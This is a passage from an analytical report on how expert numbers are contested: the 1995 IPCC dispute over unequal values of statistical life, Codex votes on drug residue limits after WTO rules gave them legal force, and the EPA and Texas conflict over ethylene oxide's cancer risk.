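The total affects how much emission reduction a cost-benefit analysis justifies. David Pearce (2003), in *The Social Cost of Carbon and Its Policy Implications*, explained that cuts should continue until avoiding one more tonne costs as much as the damage that tonne would do. Suppose a tonne does $10 of damage at the unequal values, half of it through deaths. At the rich-country value, the damage from deaths rises from $5 to about $31, which brings the total to about $36. Measures that cost between $10 and $36 a tonne would then be justified, although the forecasts of warming and deaths are the same.

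### From Geneva to Rome

Preventing a doubling of carbon dioxide appeared to cost more than 2% of world output, which was more than the estimated damage. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a small campaign group in London, argued that if governments had accepted these figures, the world would have been told that it was cheaper to do little.

That comparison is cruder than the cost-benefit rule, because the cheapest cuts can be worth making even if preventing the whole doubling costs more than it saves. David Pearce denied that the work was a case for inaction and said he had often called for action himself. But a delegate who opposed emission limits could easily have quoted the two percentages side by side.

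India complained first. Before the spring 1995 climate summit in Berlin, its environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to ministers in other countries that the calculations were "absurd and discriminatory" and should be "purged from the process". *How much is a life worth?*, a 2007 Global Dashboard blog post, credits Meyer with alerting developing countries. The Global Commons Institute gathered signatures for a protest letter and used the phrase "Economics of Genocide" in one of its submissions.

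The working group met in Geneva in late July to approve a summary of its report. India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru said the work contained errors. Cuba rejected the text outright and Brazil formally protested. Delegates called for one value for all lives, preferably the higher one. The authors would not change the chapter, which the summary had to reflect, so the meeting ended in deadlock.

David Pearce told New Scientist in August that "we won't be revising" the chapter. He called the dispute one of "scientific correctness versus political correctness" and suggested that the IPCC could drop the chapter. Pearce's co-authors included R. K. Pachauri, an Indian economist who later chaired the IPCC, so the two sides did not divide neatly into rich and poor countries. The chapter had already passed scientific and governmental review, according to Times Higher Education, which also reported that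 campaigners planned to picket Pearce's office.

Governments approved a summary at a special session in Montreal in October. They kept the damage estimates but added extensive reservations. The summary acknowledges that there is "no consensus about how to value statistical lives" and that almost all the studies had valued lives in developing countries below those in developed ones. It explains that valuing all lives at the world average could leave total damage unchanged, while valuing them all at the rich-country figure would increase it severalfold. It puts the damage at "a few per cent of world GDP" instead of 1.5% to 2%. It also reports published estimates of between $5 and $125 for each tonne of carbon emitted, without endorsing any of them.

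According to Times Higher Education, the new summary stated that the authors would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had valued all lives equally. The approved text is more careful, since it draws no conclusion about whether the benefits of emission cuts exceed their costs. David Pearce still formally dissented from it. He had already accepted that using the same value for every life might be legitimate, but he saw no scientific basis for applying the highest value to everybody.

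The full IPCC met in Rome in December to adopt the whole assessment. Before the meeting ended, the Welsh MP Cynog Dafis asked whether the British delegation would oppose cost-benefit material that valued lives unequally. A minister replied that the Montreal summary already reflected reservations about that material, according to Hansard (1995), the record of the UK Parliament. The main resistance in Rome came from oil producers, who wanted no action on emissions until the science was certain. They spent much of the week trying to block adoption, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 18 December 1995* (1995). Their interest was roughly the opposite of Meyer's, since a higher damage estimate strengthens the case for cutting emissions.

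### Ethics, arithmetic and bargaining

The demand for equal values was an ethical objection, so more data on what people will pay could not have resolved it. Meyer and his co-author Tony Cooper rejected any distinction by nationality, race or gender. They argued that if a theory produces unequal values, that only shows the theory does not apply.

The critics also wanted to measure damage by the compensation people would accept for a loss, instead of what they would pay to avoid it. Income limits what people can pay but not what they can ask for, so measuring by compensation gives much higher figures in poor countries. The choice of method is partly technical but largely ethical, because it depends on who has a right to what. If people are entitled to an undisturbed climate, those who disturb it owe them compensation, and what the victims would pay is the wrong measure of the damage.

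Several criticisms were properly technical:

- Fankhauser assumed that poor countries would have the same share of world output in 2050 as in 1988, while other IPCC work assumed that they would grow richer. Richer people will pay more to avoid a risk, so the economists' own method should have given higher values for future deaths in those countries.
- The team left out deaths from malaria and malnutrition.
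- To get the regional percentages, the economists adjusted damages for the lower prices in poor countries but divided them by national output without the same adjustment.

The first criticism is especially strong because critics could accept willingness to pay and still find the values too low. The third concerns a mismatch in the figures. Adjusting for low prices raises the figure for a poor country's damages, so dividing it by unadjusted output overstates the country's percentage loss. Correcting this mistake, taken alone, would have weakened the campaigners' case. They raised it anyway, which is some evidence that they cared about the arithmetic as well as the result.

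Meyer and Cooper's own estimate is harder to defend. They put the damage in 2050 at between 12% and 130% of world output, and at up to 250% of output outside the OECD. They valued every life at $1.5 million and applied equal values to other losses, so a hectare of Chinese wetland counted as much as an American one. They also allowed for more warming and for some of the omitted deaths. The calculated loss can exceed a year's output because the value of a life does not depend on what anyone could pay, but such a loss is hard to compare with the cost of a policy, which someone has to pay. The calculation shows how much the result depends on its assumptions, and it is not a reliable forecast.

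The clearest sign of strategy was the preference for the higher value. Any common value treats people equally, but only a high one greatly increases the estimated total damage and so strengthens the case for emission cuts. In April 1995 governments had agreed to negotiate stronger commitments for industrialised countries alone, so developing countries stood to gain from a large total. The Global Commons Institute was also campaigning for equal emission rights. There was also a principled argument for the high value, since the rich countries had caused most of the damage and might reasonably pay compensation at their own rates. Nath's call to purge the calculations fits the definition of pressure better than Meyer and Cooper's paper, because the paper offered arguments that others could check. Fankhauser and Tol had both sent comments on a draft.

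### Whether the unequal values were a finding

David Pearce defended the chapter as a description of how people behave. People value risks differently, depending partly on their incomes. Tol added that the IPCC's task was to review the literature, which was "largely silent" on some of what the critics wanted. This was a fair account of the IPCC's role, but it was less convincing because the reviewers had written so much of the literature themselves.

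Pearce also warned that valuing everyone equally would lead a country to spend all its national income on saving lives. The warning has merit, because a poor country that priced safety at rich-country levels would spend money on small reductions in risk when its people would rather have food or schools. But the argument applies to people who buy their own safety, and it is much weaker when people in one country cause the risk and people in another bear it, as with climate change.

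The economists were right that researchers can measure willingness to pay, but they made a value judgment when they added the amounts across countries and presented the sum as the world's loss. That sum counts every dollar equally, whoever would have paid it, so a death counts for more where people have more money. The approved summary describes the addition as involving "difficult decisions about equity amongst countries". Calling the unequal version scientifically correct hid such a decision, though the campaigners' version also depended on one.

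Printing the total under several values would have shown governments how much the choice of value affected it. Pearce had told New Scientist that averaging the values would not change the overall conclusions much, which may well be right for an average. Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce (1998) later examined alternatives to the disputed assumptions in *Extensions and alternatives to climate change impact valuation* and found the damage estimates "quite sensitive" to them.

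### Aggregate damages in later reports

The IPCC's 2001 report openly discussed the problem of valuing lives, so Global Dashboard exaggerates when it says that nobody has dared to touch the value of life in an IPCC assessment since. *The Use of Average Damages*, a section of that report, describes applying one average value to all countries and gives the risk of death as the best example. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes this as a recommendation to weight lives by average world income to treat all human beings as equal. The solution met the ethical objection without adopting the rich-country value that would have raised the total most.

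The 2001 assessment also separated the two numbers that Meyer had compared, though the dispute may not have been the reason. One working group now covered the impacts of climate change and another the cost of cutting emissions, whereas the 1995 economics volume had dealt with both, as the IPCC's *Summary of the Second Assessment Report on Cost Issues* explains.

The damage figures changed little at first. The IPCC's *History and present state of aggregate impact estimates* (2007) gives a range of 1.5% to 3.5% of world output for the second assessment and essentially the same range for 2001. In 2007 the IPCC reported possible losses of 1% to 5% for 4°C of warming. Its estimates of the damage from one tonne of carbon dioxide ranged from minus $3, a small benefit, to $95.

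For its 2014 assessment, the IPCC treated the ethics as a subject in its own right. It held an expert meeting on economic analysis, costing methods and ethics in Lima in 2011 and published the meeting's report the next year (IPCC, 2012). The assessment then included a chapter titled *Social, Economic and Ethical Concepts and Methods* (Kolstad, Urama and colleagues, 2014), which the philosopher John Broome helped write.

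The same assessment put losses at 0.2% to 2% of income for about 2°C of further warming and called the estimates incomplete. Its section on economic damage drew on a survey by Tol that contained errors. Bob Ward of the London School of Economics had told Tol and the journal about errors in an earlier version. That version showed net benefits from warming below about 2°C, but the corrected analysis showed only negative effects. These ordinary mistakes mattered for policy even though the value of a life was not in dispute.

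By 2022 the IPCC had concluded that the available methods differed too much to support a robust range of global damage estimates. A government that wants an estimate for a cost-benefit analysis must therefore choose for itself which studies to use and what value to place on a life.

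## Food safety limits before and after world trade law relied on them

Since 1995, world trade law has used the food standards of one body, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, as its benchmark. A government that wants to keep a drug residue out of imported beef therefore has less choice than one that wants a damage estimate for climate policy, which can pick from many. Codex is a joint body of the United Nations' food agency, FAO, and its health agency, WHO. It had set standards since the 1960s and carried on much as before after 1995, so its record is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of how legal force affects a panel's numbers.

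### From a harmless dose to a residue limit

Farmers give cattle and pigs drugs that leave traces in the meat. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives, a group of independent scientists, assesses the risk to people who eat it. The committee looks for the highest dose with no observed effect, usually in animals, and divides it by a safety factor, often 100, to allow for differences between species and between people. The result is the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. The committee then proposes maximum residue limits for each type of meat, low enough to keep someone who eats a lot below that intake.

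Suppose a hypothetical drug has no observed effect at a daily dose of 100 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. Dividing by a safety factor of 100 gives an acceptable daily intake of 1 microgram per kilogram, or 60 micrograms for a person who weighs 60 kilograms. Now suppose the drug's limits are 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney, which are the limits Codex later set for ractopamine, according to 3tres3's *UN food safety body sets limits on ractopamine*. Someone who eats 300 grams of muscle, 100 grams of liver and 50 grams of kidney a day, all containing the drug at the limit, takes in 11.5 micrograms. A critic could dispute the no-effect dose, the safety factor or the assumed diet.

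Government delegates review the proposal in a specialist committee, and the full Codex membership decides whether to adopt it at the last of eight steps. Codex normally works by consensus, but a simple majority can adopt a limit if members call a vote.

### What the 1995 agreement changed

Before 1995, a government that disliked a standard could let it pass and ignore it at home. In *Changing the Codex*, Veggeland and Borgen (2002) describe a "gentleman's club" whose members avoided obstructing one another, and note that members gave up little by doing so because the standards had so little authority.

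The World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health took effect on 1 January 1995. It requires members to base their food safety rules on international standards where these exist, and it names Codex as the source. Codex limits had previously been only persuasive, but they now carry a presumption in their favour in trade disputes. A country with a stricter rule has to justify it with a risk assessment, even if it voted against the Codex limit.

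A British minister correctly told Parliament that October that the limits still did not bind governments, according to Hansard (1995). But Pereira, in *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate*, argues that the standards "strip national regulators of their discretion" because the trade agreements refer to them. The WTO's appeal judges softened the effect in 1998, when they ruled that a measure "based on" a Codex standard need not match it. The European Union still lost that case because it had not based its ban on hormone-treated beef on an adequate risk assessment. In 2005 Codex abolished the procedure by which governments declared whether they accepted a standard, according to Suppan.

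### The same hormones, four years apart

The dispute behind the beef case began before the agreement. The European Community had banned growth hormones that American ranchers used, and in 1988 the United States responded by announcing tariffs on about $100 million of European goods. American officials saw the ban as a way to protect European farmers, who were producing too much beef. Carol Kramer of the US agriculture department wrote in *Implications of the hormone controversy for international food safety standards*, published in Resources, that most observers thought the ban was a political decision to reassure worried consumers.

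In July 1991, the Codex Alimentarius Commission considered limits for four of the hormones. Its report of the session records that the European Community objected in principle to limits for drugs it had banned, but not to the expert committee's evaluation. Supporters of the limits replied that countries could go on banning the hormones whatever Codex decided. Codex rejected the limits, with only 12 countries in favour. Finland, Norway and Sweden were among the 12, although they too prohibited the hormones as growth promoters.

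In July 1995, six months after the trade agreement took effect, Codex again considered limits for the four hormones, along with a fifth. The EU asked to postpone the decision until after a conference it was organising, but narrowly lost the vote. The United States then obtained a secret ballot, and Codex adopted the limits. The table includes the later vote on ractopamine and a 1995 vote on bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows give more milk.

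| Year | Question | Ballot | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Adopt limits for four growth hormones | Named | 12 | 27 | 9 |
| 1995 | Postpone limits for five growth hormones | Named | 28 | 31 | 5 |
| 1995 | Adopt limits for five growth hormones | Secret | 33 | 29 | 7 |
| 1995 | Postpone limits for bovine somatotropin | Named | 33 | 31 | 6 |
| 2012 | Adopt limits for ractopamine | Secret | 69 | 67 | 7 |

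The ballot on adoption was secret, but the named vote on postponement just before it is a fair guide to who voted for the limits. Of the 31 countries that opposed postponement, only seven had voted for the limits in 1991. Six had voted against them (including China, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia), eight had abstained and ten had not voted. Fewer countries moved the other way. Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland had supported the limits in 1991 but now wanted to postpone them. Finland and Sweden had just joined the EU, which may explain their change, but Norway and Switzerland had not. By 1995, letting through a limit they did not intend to follow could expose these countries to a trade dispute, a risk they had not faced in 1991.

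Little of this concerned the experts' numbers. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's 1995 report, delegates argued over whether to decide on the available science alone or to weigh other factors as well. In 1991 the Europeans had said that farmers did not need the hormones and that consumers were uneasy about them. Kramer called this a "fourth criterion", in addition to safety, quality and effectiveness. Opposing a limit on such grounds is ordinary politics and does not dispute the panel's finding. After losing the vote, the European Commission's observer went further and warned that the secret ballot cast doubt on the value of Codex standards and that Europe might rethink its participation. Several EU governments immediately disowned the threat.

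### Ractopamine, where the number itself came under attack

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs leaner. The expert committee proposed limits, which the United States and other meat exporters wanted adopted, while the EU and China led the resistance. This time the opponents disputed the science. The EU's food safety authority reviewed the expert committee's study and concluded that the data were not good enough to derive an acceptable daily intake, so there was no basis for any limit. The EU presented this review to Codex in 2010, according to *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (2012).

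China submitted its own residue studies. The expert committee examined them and kept its limits, but conceded that its assumed diet left out lung and that people in China might need a separate limit if they ate a lot of it. American Institute in Taiwan (2012), a rebuttal from the office that represents the United States in Taiwan, stresses that the concession did not affect the limits for other tissues. That is correct, but the episode is still a good example of legitimate criticism from an interested party, because China offered evidence and the committee checked it and accepted part of it.

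After Codex failed to agree in 2011, American officials complained in a statement from the US trade representative's office that "political considerations" should not cloud its decisions. In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records that the EU requested a secret ballot, a procedure the European Commission's observer had deplored in 1995. Members approved the secret ballot by 92 to 41, decided by 68 to 64 to vote on the limits, and then adopted them by 69 to 67.

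The EU said afterwards that about 45 European countries had opposed the limits, along with China, Russia, India, Turkey, Iran and others (3tres3, *Statement by the EU on ractopamine*). The Cattle Site's *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Residue Levels for Beef* (2012) lists the United States, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ghana and the Philippines as supporters, along with most of the world outside Europe, which is hard to reconcile with the 67 votes against. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explained that a Codex limit would make it easier for the United States to challenge countries that kept ractopamine out.

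USDA, the US agriculture department, reported that the opposition rested mainly on consumer concerns and that the experts had settled the science, apart from the limit for lung. This account omits the European review. But the EU had also banned hormones whose evaluation it accepted, so a better study of ractopamine would probably not have changed its vote. The trade agreement gives governments a reason to express such objections as toxicology, because a WTO panel gives much more weight to a risk assessment than to consumer unease. That may be why the Europeans disputed the number in 2010 and not in 1991. The two drugs also differ, and the data on ractopamine may have been weaker.

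### Limits that never arrive

Opponents can also try to prevent a limit from existing. IATP, a campaign group, welcomed Codex's failure to agree on limits for bovine somatotropin, explaining that governments keep much more leeway at home without an international limit. According to Third World Network, Codex set the matter aside because any vote would have been too close. DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015) reports that the expert committee had produced its third assessment, but the limits were still at the last step 20 years after first reaching it.

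The EU and its allies tried to stop the experts from even assessing zilpaterol, another growth promoter. They argued that they would block any limit, so an evaluation would waste the experts' time. The drug met all the criteria for evaluation, and Codex sent it to the experts in 2012 after FAO's lawyer advised that members needed predictable procedures. This is the clearest case of pressure on the panel in the Codex record, because the objection would have applied whatever the evidence showed.

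When the limits for zilpaterol eventually came up for debate, the arguments were again about the science. Russia said the experts had ignored people with heart disease, according to Baby Milk Action's *Codex Commission (CAC44)*. Leprêtre reports the familiar complaint that the limits did not cover all the tissues people eat.

### Who came to the meetings

Veggeland and Borgen counted delegates at four meetings of the Codex committee on general principles, which sets rules for all of Codex. They singled out the Cairns Group, a coalition of farm-exporting countries such as Australia and Argentina that campaigns for freer trade.

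| | 1989 | 1992 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries attending | 23 | 19 | 54 | 57 |
| Delegates | 62 | 58 | 193 | 193 |
| Average delegation | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Delegates from Cairns Group countries | 9 | 12 | 46 | 50 |

Most of the growth came from more countries attending, and a little from larger delegations. The Cairns Group made up about a quarter of the countries throughout, but its share of delegates rose from 15% to 26%.

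The evidence on who these delegates were is weaker than Veggeland and Borgen suggest. They write that most delegates in 2000 and 2001 came from diplomatic services and from trade, finance and foreign ministries, but their own counts are 32 and 41 out of 193, or 17% and 21%. For the earlier meetings, they report ten such delegates "in 1989 and 1992". If that means ten at each meeting, the share was already about 16% and barely moved until 2001. If it means ten in total, the share roughly doubled. The number from foreign ministries alone clearly rose, from none in 1989 to 14 in 2001. Veggeland and Borgen did not count industry representatives, so it is impossible to tell from their data whether companies became more active.

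The researchers also attended the 2001 meeting as observers with the Norwegian delegation. Delegates drafting principles for risk analysis divided as they did in WTO farm talks. The United States and the Cairns Group wanted little room for precaution or for factors other than science, while the EU wanted more. A WHO official reminded the delegates that risk analysis was about health first and trade second. All three disputes the researchers followed ended in postponement. But they have no comparable observations from before 1995, and the 1991 hormone vote had already set the European Community against the big meat exporters.

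### Whether growth alone could explain it

Conflict might have increased simply because Codex had more members and the world traded more food. FAO's *The Commission* describes interest in Codex as growing steadily from the beginning, with developing countries increasingly involved. Membership is easier to check than trade. Codex had 144 member countries in 1993, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report of that year's session, and 163 when Veggeland and Borgen wrote. Membership thus grew by 13%, while attendance at the committee they studied tripled between 1992 and 2001. Most of the newcomers must have been countries that could have attended earlier but had not.

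Growing trade is harder to rule out as an explanation because the figures cover only four meetings. Delegates' statements are better evidence, because some delegates named the WTO as their reason for objecting. In 1995 France reserved its position on a group of cereal standards because the WTO might use even their optional provisions as a reference. At another session the Codex Alimentarius Commission adopted guidelines by 46 votes to 16, and the United States protested that members had not had time to consider the guidelines' legal effect under the WTO agreements. So the worry extended beyond Europe and beyond hormones. At its 1995 session, the Commission also complained that its agenda left too little time for debate, given the "new relevance" of its standards.

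Comparing 1991 with 1995 could also understate the agreement's effect, because governments that saw the change coming may have begun to fight earlier. By 1991, trade negotiators had already named Codex in their draft agreement, and delegates mentioned those talks in the hormone debate. Most likely, a trade quarrel started the hormone conflict and the agreement made losing a vote more damaging. The agreement also gave countries with no part in that quarrel a reason to attend.

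### The limits nobody fights over

At the 2012 session where it split over ractopamine, Codex adopted more than 270 pesticide limits, limits for three other veterinary drugs, and over 150 food additive provisions. The ractopamine vote covered eight limits, for four tissues in two animals, so about 97% of that session's residue limits passed without a vote. Alemanno and Capodieci (2012) called the ractopamine deadlock "somewhat unusual" for a body that adopts dozens of standards a year by consensus.

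The 97% figure somewhat overstates agreement within Codex. It leaves out limits that opponents had stalled, such as the one for bovine somatotropin, and a limit can pass without a vote while governments record reservations about it. Several governments did so over pesticides in 1991, before the trade agreement, and again in 1995. Still, all 270 pesticide limits had the same standing in trade law as the ractopamine limits, so legal force alone evidently does not cause a fight. The bitter disputes involved drugs that farmers in some countries used to boost production and that other large markets refused to accept.

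The arrangement is still in place. When Codex met in Geneva in July 2026, FAO counted 188 member countries plus the EU and still described Codex texts as voluntary. *Codex adopts standards on chicken meat and allergen labeling* (Whitworth, 2026) reports that governments approved guidelines on *Campylobacter* and *Salmonella* in chicken meat at that session. FAO's members had also approved an extra $500,000 for the Codex secretariat for 2026 and 2027. Funding for the expert committees has been a concern since at least 2012, when the United States and the EU, on opposite sides over ractopamine, jointly warned that the panels needed more money. They raised the possibility of taking it from non-government sources, subject to FAO and WHO rules meant to keep the experts independent.

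## Ethylene oxide: one cancer estimate and its challengers

Two American government agencies studied the same group of workers and reached estimates of ethylene oxide's cancer risk that differ by a factor of about 2,000. Chemical companies turn the gas into products such as ethylene glycol, and commercial plants use it to sterilize medical devices and spices. The EPA's IRIS program published its toxicity value in December 2016. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which issues air permits in a state whose plants release nearly half of the country's ethylene oxide, published a rival value in May 2020.

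### From 18,000 workers to one number

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research agency, had followed 18,235 workers from sterilizing plants until 1998. Its researchers had air samples from 1976 to 1985, and for years without measurements they estimated each worker's exposure with a statistical model that used details such as the size of the sterilizer.

EPA's *Evaluation of the Inhalation Carcinogenicity of Ethylene Oxide* (2016) relied on lymphoid cancers (non-Hodgkin lymphoma, myeloma and lymphocytic leukaemia), which had killed 53 of the workers, and breast cancer in women, with more than 200 cases. Both became more common as exposure rose. EPA judged the human studies strong but not conclusive on their own, and classified the gas as carcinogenic to humans after adding evidence from animals and from the gas's effects on DNA.

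EPA then derived the unit risk in six steps.

1. It fitted a dose-response curve. Risk rose steeply at low exposures and then levelled off, so EPA used two straight lines that meet at a bend. It kept only the lower, steeper line, because people who live near a plant breathe far less of the gas than the workers did.
2. It allowed for chance. EPA calculated the concentration that would cause a 1% extra lifetime risk, and then took the lower end of the confidence interval around that concentration. A lower concentration implies a more potent chemical, so the result is a reasonable upper bound instead of a best guess. For deaths from lymphoid cancers, the concentration works out at about 5 parts per billion (ppb).
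3. It drew a straight line from that point down to zero, on the grounds that the gas causes cancer by damaging DNA.
4. It converted deaths into cases, since many people survive lymphoid cancers.
5. It added breast cancer.
6. It adjusted for childhood. EPA assumes that chemicals of this type are ten times as potent in the first two years of life and three times as potent from then until age 16. Averaged over 70 years, the factor is (2 × 10 + 14 × 3 + 54 × 1) ÷ 70, or about 1.66.

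| Stage of the calculation | Extra lifetime risk per ppb |
|---|---|
| Deaths from lymphoid cancers | 0.0020 |
| Cases of lymphoid cancers | 0.0053 |
| Cases of breast cancer in women | 0.0015 |
| Cases of both | 0.0061 |
| Cases of both, from adult exposure only | 0.0055 |
| Cases of both, with the childhood adjustment | 0.0091 |

The combined figure is lower than the sum of the two separate upper bounds because EPA added the best estimates before taking an upper bound. EPA recalculated the risk for adult exposure because all the workers were adults, then applied the childhood factor to the result. Strictly speaking, the final value applies to women. It is 0.005 per microgram per cubic metre, which makes ethylene oxide ten times as potent as chloroprene.

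EPA had "relatively high" confidence in the total cancer risk estimate, but more in the breast cancer part than in the lymphoid part, which makes up most of the total. The lymphoid estimate was based on fewer people, and its exposure-response curve bent so sharply that EPA had difficulty choosing a model. Alternative calculations put the lymphoid risk between half and three times EPA's chosen estimate. Estimates from mouse and rat studies were roughly a hundred times lower than those from human data. EPA preferred the human data because they don't require extrapolating from rodents to people.

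### How Texas reached a lower value

TCEQ used the same cohort but made three different choices. It left out breast cancer, after concluding that the evidence for a link was insufficient. It estimated the risk of dying from a lymphoid cancer instead of the risk of getting one. And it fitted a single curve to the whole range of exposures, using a log-linear model, in which the logarithm of the risk rises in proportion to exposure. The most heavily exposed workers had far less cancer than the steep rise at low exposures would predict, so a single curve fitted to all the workers starts out much shallower.

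Texas agreed with EPA on other points. It accepted that the gas damages DNA, extended its estimate to low doses in a straight line and applied EPA's childhood adjustment.

In EPA's intermediate figures, counting cases instead of deaths raises the lymphoid estimate by a factor of about 2.6, and including breast cancer adds around 15%. Together these account for a factor of about three in the gap. The remaining factor of roughly 700 must come almost entirely from the curve and how each agency fitted it.

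Breast cancer adds little to EPA's total, but including it would greatly increase the Texas value. EPA thought the true breast cancer risk could plausibly be as low as a quarter of its estimate, but probably no lower. Even at that level, adding breast cancer alone would make the Texas value more than a hundred times larger.

### The two values in one unit

The Texas assessment gives a unit risk of 0.0000041 per ppb. The table compares it with the IRIS value, using the same arithmetic as for chloroprene.

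| | IRIS, 2016 | Texas, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra lifetime risk per ppb | 0.0091 | 0.0000041 |
| Concentration for a risk of 1 in 100,000 | 0.0011 ppb | 2.4 ppb |
| Risk from breathing 0.1 ppb for life | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 2.4 million |

By either comparison, the values differ by a factor of about 2,200. Ratios above 20,000 come from comparing concentrations at different levels of risk. Texas sets its long-term guideline at a cancer risk of one in 100,000, which gives 2.4 ppb. The IRIS summary gives the concentration for a risk of one in a million, about 0.0001 ppb. The ratio of these concentrations is 24,000, but a factor of ten in it comes from the agencies' choice of risk level rather than from the toxicology.

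EPA's usual upper limit of acceptable risk, 100 in a million, corresponds to 0.011 ppb under the IRIS estimate and 24 ppb under the Texas estimate, which is about 2,200 times higher. Regulators using the IRIS value would find unacceptable risks around many plants that regulators using the Texas value would have no reason to examine.

### Ten years of review, then the petitions

Industry began commenting long before the value was final. The American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main trade group, sent extensive comments on the drafts EPA released in 2006 and 2013. According to EPA's *Reconsideration of the 2020 National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2022), the public had three chances to comment, and the agency's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, reviewed the work twice. An assessment normally gets one review. The board also made specific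 recommendations on which dose-response models to prefer, so agency staff did not choose the disputed curve alone.

In September 2018 the Chemistry Council filed a request for correction under the Information Quality Act, which lets people challenge the accuracy of information that agencies publish. The request objected to EPA's use of the new value in the 2018 edition of its nationwide air pollution screening. EPA replied more than three years later, in December 2021, and stood by the value.

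In August 2020, under the first Trump administration, EPA issued a rule for about 200 plants that make miscellaneous organic chemicals. Using the IRIS value, the agency found the cancer risk from the plants' ethylene oxide emissions unacceptable and required tighter controls on tanks, vents and leaking equipment. TCEQ had sent EPA a draft of its own assessment but did not finish it until two months after the comment period closed, and EPA declined to consider an unfinished value.

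The Chemistry Council, TCEQ and Huntsman Petrochemical then asked EPA to reconsider the rule and use the Texas value. EPA agreed in 2021 to look again but rejected the request in December 2022. It said that leaving out breast cancer was "not scientifically sound" and that the data did not support Texas's model. It also cited its standing policy of normally preferring IRIS values to those of other bodies. No law required that preference, but it made it harder for another body's value to replace the IRIS value.

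In *Huntsman Petrochemical v. EPA*, the industry challengers took the dispute to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. They objected to the model, the choice of worker studies and the exposure estimates, among other technical decisions. The court ruled for EPA in August 2024. The judges had to decide whether the agency had acted arbitrarily, not whether 0.0091 was the best estimate. An agency can win such a case with a number that later turns out to be wrong, if it gave good reasons for using it.

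### What the National Academies found

TCEQ asked the National Academies to review its 2020 assessment. A committee met ten times between March 2024 and January 2025 and wrote a highly critical report. The National Academies said the committee was "not confident" in the conclusions of the Texas hazard assessment, the step that had excluded breast cancer.

Much of the criticism concerned comparison groups. People who get and keep jobs tend to be healthier than the general population, so comparing workers with everyone else can hide the harm from an exposure. For example, the sterilizer workers died of cancers of the blood and lymph system at exactly the rate national figures predicted, but workers with more exposure were more likely to die of these cancers than those with less. For breast cancer, Texas had relied on comparisons with the general population, and the committee told it to compare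 workers with one another instead.

The committee also objected to three parts of the dose-response work:

- Texas estimated deaths, although a limit meant to protect health should count everyone who falls ill.
- It did not properly consider flexible curves or give priority to fitting the low exposures, which are the ones that matter for people living near a plant.
- It tested its model against about 2,000 men who had worked at Union Carbide chemical plants. The test used 25 deaths from lymphoid cancer, whereas the latest published analysis had reported 17, so outside scientists could not check the rest.

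The committee agreed with Texas's childhood adjustment and its use of human data, and described the state's effort to assess the gas as proactive.

The review does not establish that the IRIS value is correct. The committee's task excluded both the IRIS assessment and the Texas appendix criticising it, and the committee did not calculate a value of its own. If TCEQ followed every recommendation, its value would almost certainly rise, but the report does not show whether it would end up near EPA's.

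After releasing the report, the Academies changed some of the text, and footnotes mark eight of the affected sentences or paragraphs in the summary and the dose-response chapter. Most of the notes describe clarifications, for example of which evidence Texas had considered or what its guidelines allow. Two notes, one in each chapter, record that the Academies removed material "beyond the scope of the committee's review". No numbered finding or recommendation in the summary carries such a note. The notes do not identify who asked for the changes, so they are poor evidence of pressure. Correcting a description of somebody else's work is normal, and marking the correction is better practice than making it silently.

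### Natural production, the curve and sterile devices

Critics of the IRIS value have a good biological argument. The human body makes ethylene oxide from another gas, ethylene, some of which comes from gut bacteria. *Ethylene Oxide Final Rule*, a commentary from the advocacy group American Council on Science and Health, puts this internal supply at the equivalent of constantly breathing 0.56 to 4.5 ppb. City air contains 0.1 to 0.2 ppb. Under the IRIS value, a concentration at least 500 times smaller than the body's own supply carries a cancer risk of one in 100,000.

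The IRIS value would imply that ethylene oxide produced inside the body causes one of the two cancers in 0.5% to 4% of women. That is a lot to attribute to one natural substance, though it is not impossible, since about one in eight American women develops breast cancer at some point.

EPA replied that the value measures the risk added by emissions. The sterilizer workers' bodies also made the gas, so comparing more and less exposed workers already accounts for it. This answers the charge that EPA overlooked the background, but it does not explain why the risk should climb most steeply with tiny additions to a dose everybody already carries. The National Academies' committee considered internal production relevant to cancer but supported Texas's conclusion that it may not help in deriving a value for outdoor air, so Texas's rival number does not depend on this argument either.

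The critics' other strong point is the choice of curve, which accounts for most of the gap. In its own assessment, TCEQ compared the lymphoid cancer deaths that EPA's model predicts with the number that occurred, and argued that the model predicts too many. The committee dismissed the comparison because TCEQ had started from national death rates, which would make any model overpredict deaths in a group of healthy workers. But the committee agreed that neither the single curve nor the two-line model was better on a standard measure of fit. The worker data as a whole therefore don't settle which curve to use, and the two imply very different risks at low exposure.

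The main reason for choosing the steeper curve is that it may better fit the low end of the data. Measurements were also poorest in the early years, when exposures were highest, and such errors can make a curve look flatter than it is. These are sound reasons to expect a risk well above the Texas value, but they help less in deciding whether EPA's exact slope is right. *Ethylene Oxide* (2019), a review in *Dose-Response*, described EPA's unit risk as one of the highest ever published for the gas.

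Companies use ethylene oxide to sterilize about 20 billion medical devices a year, half of all those used in the United States, according to EPA's *Proposed Reconsideration for 2024 Commercial Sterilizer Rule*. Some of these devices cannot tolerate heat or moisture. If a strict rule closed sterilizing plants, patients could suffer, and an official would have to weigh that against the cancers prevented. The risk to patients is a good reason to allow plants more time or to choose controls carefully, but it does not affect how potent the gas is.

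### The sterilizer rule and the exemptions

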